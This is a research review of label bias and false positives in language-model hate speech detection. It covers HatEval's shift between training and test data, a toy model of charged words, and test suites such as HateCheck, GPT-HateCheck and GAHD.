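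Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to 279 tasks, 25 of them on toxic language, using ten versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon. With two examples or none in the prompt, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the versions without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) averaged around 0.9. Eight examples lowered the average RSD to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. For a balanced task with two labels and an overall accuracy of 60%, an RSD of 0.4 means 84% accuracy on one class and 36% on the other. These are averages over very different tasks, some with many labels, so they don't show how biased the models were on hate speech.

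Larger and instruction-tuned models had a lower RSD but often a higher BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz take this to mean that these models were more accurate across most classes but also more confident about some labels than others.

They also compared five sets of eight examples for each task. For the smallest Llama-2 model without instruction tuning, the average BiasScore was almost the same for the best sets (0.068) and the worst (0.071), but RSD was 0.38 for the best and 1.08 for the worst. For the instruction-tuned version, BiasScore differed more, at 0.095 for the best sets and 0.197 for the worst. RSD is more relevant to moderation because it reflects the labels that users' posts would receive. For hate speech, though, it is simpler to report the false positive and false negative rates, which also show the direction of the bias.

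### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a value of Fei and colleagues' measure for any model released in 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that the measure requires label probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which models provide them, up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't. OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them only in some configurations, and only for the five most likely tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. If "neutral" isn't among those five, researchers can't read its probability.

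Part of the reason is that many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes an error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Even if available, these probabilities might reveal little about bias, because the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model produces the label. Probabilities can be uninformative in other models too. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that only two of nine models provided them, and that most of those models' scores were above 0.99.

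Researchers could get around this by giving a commercial model the random strings many times and counting its answers. With 100 independent answers at a temperature of 1.0, the standard error of the estimated probability would be at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a shift as large as GPT-J's. However, a modern model might respond that a string of random words makes no sense instead of classifying it.

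Open-weight models don't have the access problem, and Guo and Yuan provide the closest recent evidence. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, with eight and nine billion parameters, along with three diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. For each text x they computed the log-odds of the two label names:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

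Log-odds of zero mean the model has no preference between the labels. GPT-J's prior of 0.95 to 0.05 gives log-odds of about 2.9 in favour of "hate". In 92.5% of cases where the log-odds were above 3 or below −3, the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label.

The table below gives the share of texts that received the first label of each pair, with eight examples in the prompt. Both classes were equally common, so an accurate model would give the first label to about 50% of the texts.

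| Label names | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% |
| clean / toxic | 61% | 46% |
| safe / unsafe | 10% | 0% |

The first three pairs used the same film reviews and changed only the label names. Like Fei and colleagues' experiment, this comparison shows how much the results depend on the label names, here for Qwen3.5, a model released in February 2026. In every prompt with four or more examples, Qwen3.5 called at most 3% of texts "safe", regardless of the examples' order. Accuracy would not have revealed this, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as random guessing.

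These results show that strong label bias still exists, but not that the texts' vocabulary causes it. Guo and Yuan fed the models random words from the task's texts, but only to correct the models' answers. This fixed 16 of 45 badly biased cases, the same number as a correction based on placeholders such as "N/A". If the texts' vocabulary had been the main cause, the random words should have worked better. This evidence is weak, however, because both corrections failed in most cases and film reviews had little domain-label bias to correct.

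For closed models, label counts are easier to obtain than probabilities. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, divides the number of times models chose a label by the number of times human annotators did. A value above 1 means that the models used the label too often. For "hateful" the ratio was 0.20, so the models used the label only a fifth as often as the annotators. GPT-J did the opposite on TweetEval-hate, so a bias towards "hate" can't be assumed for every model and dataset. Because the ratio compares only totals, it can't be used to determine whether the models tended to avoid the label in general, misunderstood Bengali insults, or applied a stricter definition of hate than the annotators did.

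## How hard examples could cause domain-label bias

In three sentences near the end of their paper, Fei and colleagues observe that models that rely on word associations from pretraining are likely to fall for hard examples, and suggest that, to some degree, such examples "could also be a source of large domain-label bias on many datasets". They leave unstated that hard examples fill a dataset with words that the model links to "hate".

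Their main explanation is the ordinary vocabulary of a subject, such as the medical words linked to "sick". Hard examples would add to this effect. They can't be the only cause of a large bias, since GPT-J also had one on financial statements and poems, which weren't selected for being misleading.

Fei and colleagues never varied the number of hard examples in a dataset in their experiments. A year later, Reif and Schwartz still listed the features of the input text among the influences on label bias that researchers had "posited".

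### A toy model of charged words

Suppose a model ignores word order, and each word adds a fixed amount s(w) to the log-odds of "hate" over "neutral". For a text of n words,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{hate})}{P(\text{neutral})} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i)$$

and a total of S corresponds to a probability for "hate" of 1 / (1 + e^(−S)). Most words add nothing, but a few charged words, such as slurs, add 2 each.

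In a corpus of 20-word texts where one word in ten is charged, a string of 20 words drawn at random contains two charged words on average. Its average log-odds are then 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. If only one word in a hundred is charged, the average log-odds are 0.4, a probability of 0.60.

These are the probabilities for a string with average log-odds. Fei and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, which gives lower figures because the strings vary. In the first corpus, about 12% of strings contain no charged words and get a probability of 0.5. The average probability over all strings is 0.90 in the first corpus and 0.57 in the second. If random English words contain no charged words, the domain-label bias is 0.40 and 0.07 respectively.

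To reach GPT-J's prior of 0.95 in this way, about one word in seven would have to be charged, which seems like a lot, even for angry tweets about immigration. But the prior doesn't have to come from slurs alone. Tweets in TweetEval-hate, part of the *TweetEval* collection of tweet datasets, have 25.6 tokens on average (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020). A prior of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9, or a little over 0.11 per token. Ordinary topic words such as "migrant" and "border" might together supply that much, even without hard examples.

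Real models use word order, so the toy model doesn't describe well how they treat sentences. It probably describes better how they treat random strings, which have no meaningful order. Some classifiers also behave much like the toy model on real text. *Out of Order* (2020) shuffled the words of film reviews that a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and 84% of the labels stayed the same. A single word was enough to predict the correct label for at least 60% of the reviews.

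### The measure ignores the true labels

Researchers pool the words without using the labels, so a charged word counts the same whether it comes from a hateful text or from someone quoting one.

Suppose that hateful texts and hard non-hateful texts both contain two charged words in every 20, and that plain non-hateful texts contain none. The toy model gives these results for random strings from four corpora:

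| Corpus | Charged words | Average log-odds | Average probability of "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half hateful, half plain | 1 in 20 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Half hard, half plain | 1 in 20 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Half hateful, half hard | 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.90 |
| All hateful | 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.90 |

The first two corpora have the same bias, but the model's association is useful in the first, where every text with a charged word is hateful. In the second, every such text is harmless, so the model mislabels them all. In the third, the model labels every text hateful and is right half the time.

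Hard examples therefore add charged words to a dataset, just as hateful texts do, but the resulting preference also leads to false positives on hard examples. Only the added words affect the measure, so we'd expect a high value from a dataset full of hard examples and also from one full of openly hateful texts.

### HatEval, the source of TweetEval-hate

The tweets in TweetEval-hate come from HatEval, a dataset that Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) built for *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, a competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women. It has 13,000 English tweets and 6,600 Spanish ones. To collect the tweets, the organisers monitored the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the past tweets of known haters, and filtered Twitter by keyword.

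The keywords included neutral words, insults and highly polarised hashtags. The most frequent English keywords were "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "bitch", "hoe" and "women". The organisers chose this mixture so that the dataset would reflect the differences between hate speech, offensive language and taking a political side. In effect, they were looking for hard non-hateful examples as well as hateful ones.

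At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, followed by two experts. The final label was the majority among the crowd's verdict and the two experts' labels. Only about 10% of the tweets were hateful, so the organisers raised the share to about 42% in both the training and test data. This alone could increase domain-label bias, because it adds words from hateful tweets to the pool.

Fei and colleagues drew their random words from the test tweets, so it matters that the TweetEval-hate and HatEval test sets match. TweetEval-hate has 2,970 test tweets, and Basile and colleagues counted 2,971 for HatEval in their analysis of errors. TweetEval-hate's 9,000 training tweets and 1,000 validation tweets also add up to HatEval's 10,000. Other researchers' findings about HatEval's test tweets should therefore apply to the tweets that GPT-J labelled so badly.

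The competition's entrants also found those tweets hard. Their average macro-F1 was 0.45 in English, compared with 0.68 in Spanish. The three best English systems all mislabelled the same 569 tweets, of which 507 were false positives. In one false positive, the writer fondly describes a video call with their mother, who was showing off new shoes and jokingly called herself a "bitch".

### Phrases that were hateful in training but not in testing

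Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the reason. They counted how often tweets with certain phrases were hateful in each part of the English data:

| Phrase | Hateful in training and validation data | Hateful in test data |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "MAGA" (make America great again) | 88% | 29% |
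| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| All anti-immigration phrases | 92% | 34% |
| "bitch" | 79% | 46% |

A model that labeled every tweet containing "build the wall" as hateful would almost always be right about those tweets in the training data but usually wrong in the test data. Test tweets with an anti-immigration phrase are less likely to be hateful than test tweets overall, 42% of which are hateful.

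Stappen and colleagues trained a simple neural network as a baseline. On the 2,971 test tweets, it had a recall of 94% but a precision of only 43%. It labelled 1,564 of the roughly 1,720 non-hateful tweets as hateful, a false positive rate of about 91%. Its macro-F1 works out at about 0.38, not far above GPT-J's 0.33.

At least one of the phrases appeared in 80% of the false positives, or about 1,250 tweets, so nearly three quarters of the non-hateful test tweets contain a phrase that was strongly linked with hate in the training data. Most of the non-hateful half of this test set is therefore hard examples, although nobody presents the set as a test of robustness.

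*Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (Ishmam, 2020) found the same reversal for the hashtags #BuildTheWall and #BuildThatWall. Tweets with either hashtag were hateful 98% of the time in the training data but 35% in the test data. A trained classifier gave the harmless test tweet "this needs to go viral please rt #buildthatwall" an 86% probability of being hateful, which fell to a third or less when Ishmam removed the hashtag.

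Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, counted hateful tweets for only one hashtag, #buildthatwall. Every training tweet with the hashtag was hateful, compared with about 20% of those in the test data. They then merged all the English tweets, shuffled them and split them again in the original proportions. About 60% of the tweets with the hashtag were now hateful in each part, and their classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.73.

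Stappen and colleagues also redistributed the tweets so that each part had a similar mix of phrases and labels. Their gains were much smaller, at 8.5 points or less, and two of their models did slightly worse. This may be because they seem to report the F1 score for the hateful class alone. Labelling every original test tweet hateful would already give an F1 of 0.59 for that class, so the score would reflect little of the harm from false positives and little of the benefit of removing them.

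The phrases may not account for the whole gain in either study. Shuffling also mixes the topics and dates of the tweets, so the new test set resembles the training set more closely in those ways too.

### Where each model's associations came from

The trained systems could learn from 10,000 labelled tweets that "build the wall" signals hate, while GPT-J was given only eight of those tweets at a time. If one of the eight contained #buildthatwall, its label was almost certainly "hate". But GPT-J labelled most of the test tweets hateful whichever examples it was given, and it is unlikely to have learned the same word associations from every set.

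A second result from Fei and colleagues also points to pretraining. They tested the smaller model RoBERTa-large on the same tweets without labelled examples, and its macro-F1 was 32.9%. Correcting for its response to random words from the tweets raised this to 59.0%, while a correction based on the placeholder "N/A" lowered it to 30.5%. The tweets' vocabulary seems to have skewed the model's answers even without examples, although these scores don't show which label it favoured.

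So the trained systems and GPT-J made similar mistakes on the same tweets, but probably for different reasons. The trained systems failed because a pattern in their training data didn't hold in the test data. GPT-J's associations came mostly from general text, and there is no equivalent count of how often "build the wall" appeared near "hate" in that text.

Random strings also break phrases apart, so "illegal" and "aliens" would rarely end up side by side, though "bitch" and the hashtags would stay intact. The phrase counts are good evidence that the test set is full of hard examples, but much weaker evidence that these particular words moved GPT-J's prior to 0.95, because Fei and colleagues didn't measure the contribution of individual words.

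### Other explanations

Stappen and colleagues suspect that the organisers collected the test tweets separately, using different topics or dates. Barbieri and colleagues also blame the dates for the drop between validation and test scores. Their best model's score fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. But the evidence only partly supports this explanation. According to Basile and colleagues, most of the training tweets about women came from earlier projects, while the other tweets were mainly from July to September 2018. If dates were the main problem, the phrases about women should have changed most, but the phrases about immigration did.

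Whatever its cause, a mismatch between the training and test data can explain why trained systems failed, but not much about GPT-J, which was given so little of the training data. The words in the test tweets are what matter for GPT-J.

The annotation rules may explain some of the false positives. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for classification with few examples, reproduces the dataset's guidelines. A tweet counts as hateful towards immigrants only if immigrants or refugees are its main target and it spreads or justifies hatred or violence, or tries to dehumanise, hurt or intimidate them. Hate towards women also counts, but offensive language and hate against other groups do not.

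Under these rules, annotators labelled one tweet shown by Stappen and colleagues non-hateful because its target is a man, even though it insults him with a string of sexist slurs. GPT-J's prompt did not include the rules. If the model called that tweet hateful, it would be wrong under the guidelines but right in the everyday sense of "hateful".

Two results give reason to doubt that missing rules were the main problem. Fei and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-3's prompt, and for this dataset the instruction named immigrants and women as the only relevant targets. Average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets barely changed, from 47.4% to 47.7%. In RAFT, GPT-3 had instructions but no examples and scored 0.303 on nearly the same tweets, close to the 0.30 or so it would score by labelling everything hateful.

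Even so, the labels are hard to reproduce. Crowd workers in RAFT reached a macro-F1 of only 0.72 on these tweets. Ishmam points out that some non-hateful test tweets, including one that combines #buildthewall with #sendthemhome, closely resemble hateful training tweets. If the annotators were inconsistent, some apparent hard examples are really hateful texts with the wrong label. Atapattu and colleagues reviewed 299 tweets their classifier got wrong and blamed the original label in only 3% of cases, which suggests that clear mistakes are rare, though borderline cases could be much more common.

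Newer models may benefit more than GPT-3 from having the labelling rules in the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that Llama-3 often labelled non-hateful texts hateful, and that adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt reduced these errors. Missing rules could therefore explain more of the bias in such models than in GPT-3.

However, annotation rules can explain why a model's answers disagree with the labels, but not GPT-J's response to random words, which doesn't depend on the labels. If someone relabeled every tweet in HatEval, the prior for the same prompt would still be 0.95. That figure needs an explanation based on vocabulary, whether the charged words come from hateful tweets, hard examples, or ordinary discussion of immigrants and women.

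A model can also lean towards one label on every dataset. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes work in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML used abusive labels too rarely across several datasets and prompts. The researchers linked this to training data in which most texts were not abusive. Someone who saw only a model's false positives could not tell a general lean towards "hate" from an effect of hard examples. GPT-J probably does not have such a general lean, because it showed no preference for either label when given the random English words.

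### An experiment that could decide the question

An experiment could separate the contributions of the different kinds of text:

1. Sort the test tweets into hateful, hard non-hateful and plain non-hateful ones.
2. Make random strings from the words of each group separately, with the same length and the same prompt, and compare the average log-odds of "hate" over "neutral".
3. Replace the hard tweets with plain ones and measure the bias of the whole dataset again.
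4. Restore the hard tweets, replace an equal number of hateful tweets with plain ones instead, and measure the bias once more.

Fei and colleagues' suggestion would be right for this dataset if strings from the hard tweets biased the model towards "hate" about as much as strings from the hateful tweets, and much more than strings from the plain tweets. If strings from all three groups biased it equally towards "hate", the shared topic would be the likely cause. If only strings from the hateful tweets did so, hard examples would have little to do with the bias, even if the model often got them wrong.

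Replacing the hard tweets is better than deleting them. In the toy corpus that is half hateful and half hard, deleting the hard texts leaves only hateful ones. One word in ten is still charged, so the average probability stays at 0.90, and the hard texts would wrongly appear to have no effect. Replacing them with plain texts lowers the average to 0.77. Replacing the hateful texts instead would lower it by the same amount, which is why the last step is a useful comparison.

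Log-odds are also better than probabilities here. When a model already gives "hate" a probability of 0.95, adding more charged words can hardly raise it, and removing some may hardly lower it. The effect of these changes would be easier to see in the log-odds.

If researchers define hard tweets as those containing words that GPT-J links with hate, they are bound to find that these tweets push GPT-J towards "hate". They could instead ask people to pick out tweets that look hateful but aren't, or use a list of phrases from another dataset. They would also need to check the labels of borderline tweets, since a hateful tweet mislabelled as not hateful would end up in the hard group.

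With five prompts, the whole experiment would take well under a thousand short queries to an open model such as GPT-J, because 50 texts and 20 random strings are enough for a stable estimate. HatEval has at most about 470 plain non-hateful test tweets, going by Stappen and colleagues' phrases. That is plenty for estimating the plain group's prior but too few to replace all the hard ones, so researchers could use a smaller sample of the dataset for the replacement steps.

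*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) argues that supposedly neutral inputs such as "N/A" are rare in pretraining text, so a model's response to them may be unreliable. It also calls Fei and colleagues' estimate heuristic. Strings of random words are at least as unnatural as "N/A", so the same objection applies to any test that uses them. Comparing groups of equally unnatural strings reduces this problem, but a model might still respond to a charged word differently in a string than in a real tweet.

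No one appears to have published this experiment. The closest work is probably *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), which tested whether GPT-4o wrongly flags harmless comments from three datasets more often when they contain offensive terms. But because the comments are real, any difference could also come from their meaning, and the test doesn't measure how much the words in hard examples shift the label prior for a whole dataset.

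## Test suites of harmless text that looks hateful

Researchers can check how a detector treats hard non-hateful examples without knowing where its bias comes from. An ordinary test set isn't much use for this, because it contains few such texts and the accuracy score averages them with everything else. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are counter-speech that quotes hate to condemn it. A detector that misclassifies only those 20 is 98% accurate. So is one that makes 20 unrelated mistakes, but only the first would systematically remove counter-speech.

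Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data. Each model had a macro-F1 of about 70% on held-out posts from its own dataset. But the Davidson model classified only 21% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of immigrants" as harmless, and the Founta model 59%.

They found this difference with functional tests, a software engineering method that checks a program's outputs on chosen inputs without examining how it works inside. In hate speech detection, a functional test is a set of short texts that probe one ability, such as understanding negation, and share one correct label. Other tests use similar wording with the opposite label, so a detector that relies only on keywords will do well on one kind and badly on the other.

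### How HateCheck works

Röttger and colleagues began with 59 candidate functions, meaning abilities a detector should have, which they took from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 and dropped those that needed context beyond a single text or had no widely agreed label, such as humour. Eighteen of the resulting tests contain hateful texts, including threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones.

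Most cases come from templates such as "No ___ deserves to die", which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This represents the groups equally, but it makes the suite look more varied than it is. The 133 cases of negated hate are 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups, so a model that misreads one sentence may fail seven cases.

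The first version had 3,901 cases. Five trained annotators labelled each one, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases, along with all cases from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful and 1,165 are not.

They then tested their two BERT models and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, in late 2020 and early 2021. The table gives the share of cases each system labelled correctly.

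| Cases | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
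| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful cases | Not hateful | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja classified 96.2% of the negated hate correctly but missed 91% of the hateful cases. It labelled almost nothing hateful, so it could get most negated hate right without handling negation. Slurs were an exception, as it flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed ones but only half of the hateful ones. The other three detectors also flagged hateful slurs no more often than reclaimed ones. The comparison is rough because the reclaimed slurs cover only some of the groups.

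The other three detectors got nearly all of the harmless profanity and about 85% or more of the insults to objects right, so they did not simply lean towards "hate" on every text. They failed mostly on texts that combined group names or slurs with hateful-looking phrases, as one would expect if they relied on word associations. Röttger and colleagues point out that the suite offers only indirect evidence of causes, but the two BERT models differ only in their training data. The Davidson model got 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word right, and the Founta model got none.

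These results are out of date. The four detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) of between 0.48 and 0.69, whereas four prompted models tested in September 2026 all exceeded 0.95 (Wang and Song, 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*). A high score shows that a model lacks the particular weaknesses the suite tests for, but it doesn't show that the model will do well on real posts, which are often longer than HateCheck's average of nine words and may depend on the surrounding conversation for their meaning.

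### Cases written by a language model

HateCheck's templates are also simplistic, and they make the same claims about every group, while real hate often relies on stereotypes about a particular group. In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to fix both problems by having GPT-3.5 write the cases. They covered the same functions except for the spelling variations. For each function they wrote an instruction, sometimes with an example from HateCheck or a list of slurs, and asked the model for 40 messages about each group.

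Because GPT-3.5 didn't always follow the instructions, they filtered its messages with an inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. For negated hate, the filter worked in three steps:

1. Check whether the statement "That text contains a negation" follows from the message.
2. Remove the negation words from the message.
3. Check whether what remains is hate speech against the group, and keep the original message only if it passes both checks.

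"Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed because it contains no negation. Across all functions, the filter reduced 5,874 messages to 4,731.

People then checked the messages about trans people and those about no group. They agreed with the intended label, hateful or not, for 92.7% of the filtered messages, compared with 91.5% before filtering. The filter helped more with the intended function, which an expert found in 88.6% of the messages, up from 83.3%. GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with reclaimed slurs and with harmless words that resemble slurs. When asked to reclaim a slur, it wrote "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur and so doesn't test whether a detector can handle reclaimed ones.

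The generated cases are more varied than HateCheck's and share fewer word sequences with one another. Jin and colleagues also call them more natural, because they were much more predictable to the language model GPT-2. This is weak evidence of naturalness, since text written by one language model is often predictable to another, whether or not people write that way.

Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a BERT model adapted to abusive language, on both the generated cases and the original HateCheck. It did worse on the generated cases for 10 of the 13 hateful functions, often because they expressed hate without slurs or profanity. But it did worse on HateCheck for 7 of the 11 non-hateful functions. Its average "hateful" score for harmless texts was 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on the generated cases.

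GPT-HateCheck is therefore better for finding missed hate than for finding false positives. Part of the reason may be that, for words that resemble slurs, its filter keeps only messages that the inference model classifies as not hateful. This could discard the texts that another detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

### Collecting examples against a live model

In dynamic adversarial data collection, people look for a detector's mistakes instead of researchers deciding in advance what it might get wrong. Vidgen and colleagues used this method for *Learning from the Worst*, retraining their model after each round. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) adapted it in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* for GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, 42.4% of them hateful.

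Their target was a German language model with about 335 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on existing hate speech datasets. Each of the four rounds gave the annotators a different kind of help:

1. Annotators wrote whatever they thought would mislead the model. They succeeded with 41.3% of their texts.
2. They checked machine translations of English examples from *Learning from the Worst* that the model had labelled wrongly, and wrote new texts inspired by them.
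3. They checked sentences from German newspapers that the model had labelled hateful.
4. They edited difficult examples from earlier rounds so that the correct label changed, which produced contrasting pairs.

The third round is an easy way to find hard non-hateful examples, because newspapers rarely publish hate speech. The model flagged 8,056 of one million sentences. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with those the model was most confident about, and found that only 48 were hateful.

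Training on all four rounds raised macro-F1 on GAHD's test set from 62.3% to 82.2%. Some of this gain may come from the similarity between the training and test texts, since a random split can put one text of a contrasting pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Macro-F1 rose by a similar amount on the German version of HateCheck, which is better evidence of improvement. Accuracy there rose from 36% to 94% on neutral mentions of groups, from 29% to 70% on counter-speech that quotes hate, and from 24% to 58% on negated hate. Performance on the original web datasets fell slightly.

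Goldzycher and colleagues also added 800 examples from one round at a time. The translated round, in which about three quarters of the examples were hateful, reduced accuracy on neutral mentions from 36% to 4%. The newspaper round, in which almost no examples were hateful, raised it from 36% to 81% but lowered accuracy on direct threats from 94% to 67%. Much of the effect behind these changes was probably a general shift towards the label that was more common in the added data. A mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds did better, with 91% accuracy on neutral mentions and 87% on direct threats. The mixture seems to have taught the model more about the difference between neutral mentions and threats, not just to prefer another label.

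### Do the examples describe the model or the world?

Examples chosen because one model fails on them may reveal more about that model than about hate speech. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this concern on inference and commonsense questions in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removed the test questions that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They did this with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on the questions that remained.

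Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The rankings also changed, and all but the weakest models fell several places on tests filtered with their own base model. Human annotators also disagreed more on the remaining questions, so some of the difficulty may have come from ambiguity or wrong labels.

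Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in tests that people had written against a live model. In two rounds of an inference dataset, the model that annotators had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. They have too few such datasets for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense, because a model's score is a poor measure of its ability when people keep only the questions it gets wrong.

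On GAHD, therefore, the target model's initial 62.3% can't be compared fairly with the 80.9% that GPT-4 scored without examples in the prompt. The translated and newspaper examples entered the dataset because the target model had got them wrong. But GAHD is also hard for other models. Perspective, which wasn't used to build the dataset, scored 61.0%. All five language models that Goldzycher and colleagues prompted misclassified the same 30 test examples, both with and without labelled examples in the prompt. All 30 were false positives, many of them counter-speech or reports of hate crimes.

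HateCheck largely avoids the problem because no model was used to select its cases. But Röttger and colleagues chose some functions because earlier detectors had failed at them, so newer models may have weaknesses that nobody thought to test in 2020.

### Correct labels depend on a definition

Each suite's gold labels, the answers its makers count as correct, depend on a definition of hate speech. GAHD's definition protects only marginalised groups, among which it counts poor people. Under HateCheck's definition, an insult to poor people isn't hate speech, but an insult to heterosexuals is, because sexual orientation is a protected characteristic. GAHD would label both the other way round. *HateModerate* (2023) takes its standard from content moderation policies.

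A model can therefore fail a case because it uses a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, not because it misreads the sentence. Of the 26 HateCheck cases that all four of Wang and Song's models got wrong, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets outside HateCheck's protected groups.

Putting a definition of hate speech in the prompt doesn't reliably stop models from flagging harmless text. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 had a macro-F1 of 84.8% on HateCheck with no definition and 76.7% with HateCheck's own definition. With the definition, it missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones, so the lack of a definition probably didn't cause its false positives. Mistral did better with a definition that excluded offensive attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Its error rate on misleading harmless texts was 23% with this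 definition and 35% with none.

Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, looked for errors that persist whatever the definition. This is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, so it deserves less weight than a larger study, but its design is useful. Dragomir ran two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on all of HateCheck with seven definitions in turn. Here are the results for four of them:

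| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: false positive rate | Llama 3: false negative rate | Qwen 2.5: accuracy | Qwen 2.5: false positive rate | Qwen 2.5: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 43% | 3% | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Restrictive | 84% | 36% | 7% | 88% | 23% | 7% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 86% | 32% | 6% | 89% | 28% | 3% |
| Croatian criminal law | 84% | 47% | 2% | 81% | 21% | 18% |

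Llama 3's accuracy hardly changed, although its false positive rate varied from 32% to 47%. The same legal definition gave Llama 3 its highest false positive rate and Qwen 2.5 its lowest.

Llama 3 got 355 cases wrong under every one of the seven definitions, and Qwen 2.5 got 228 wrong. Counter-speech accounted for 195 of Llama 3's persistent errors and 135 of Qwen 2.5's, more than half for each model. Negated hate and reclaimed slurs were also common among these errors. The restrictive definition explicitly excludes criticism of hateful content, yet Llama 3 recognised only 22% of the counter-speech that quotes hate as non-hateful, up from 3% with the basic definition.

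The errors that depend on the definition are harder to interpret, because Dragomir used HateCheck's labels for every definition. The Croatian law covers public incitement to violence or hatred, and "I hate immigrants" may not meet that standard, so some of Qwen 2.5's 469 false negatives under that definition could be correct applications of the law. Another definition in the thesis leaves out gender, so a model that followed it would be marked wrong for not flagging hateful texts about women. The persistent errors on counter-speech are easier to interpret, because condemning hate isn't hate speech under any of the seven definitions. They are good evidence of a weakness in these two models, but both are small and had far lower balanced accuracy than the models tested in September 2026.

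### Skewed classes and memorised cases

Since 68.8% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, a detector that labels everything hateful would be 68.8% accurate, which is better than three of the four detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.41, and its balanced accuracy 0.5.

The false positive rate avoids this problem but still depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers wrote. Perspective got 48% of the non-hateful cases right, or 55% if each of the 11 functions counts equally. Neither figure estimates how often it would flag harmless posts on a real platform, where the mix of cases is different.

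A public suite can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can inflate scores, and according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), it can happen during pretraining or fine-tuning, or after deployment. HateCheck's cases and labels have been freely available online for years. *From Specialization to Generalization* notes that outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, and that it's especially hard to tell whether a model has seen the labels as well as the texts.

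Giving a model the start of a text and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word is a common but unreliable check for whether it was trained on that text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed from a model's training data every text it had completed, retrained the model from scratch, and found that it could still complete some of them, partly because of near-duplicates and short overlapping passages. The check would be even less reliable for HateCheck, because a model could easily complete "No Muslim deserves to" with "die" without having seen the sentence.

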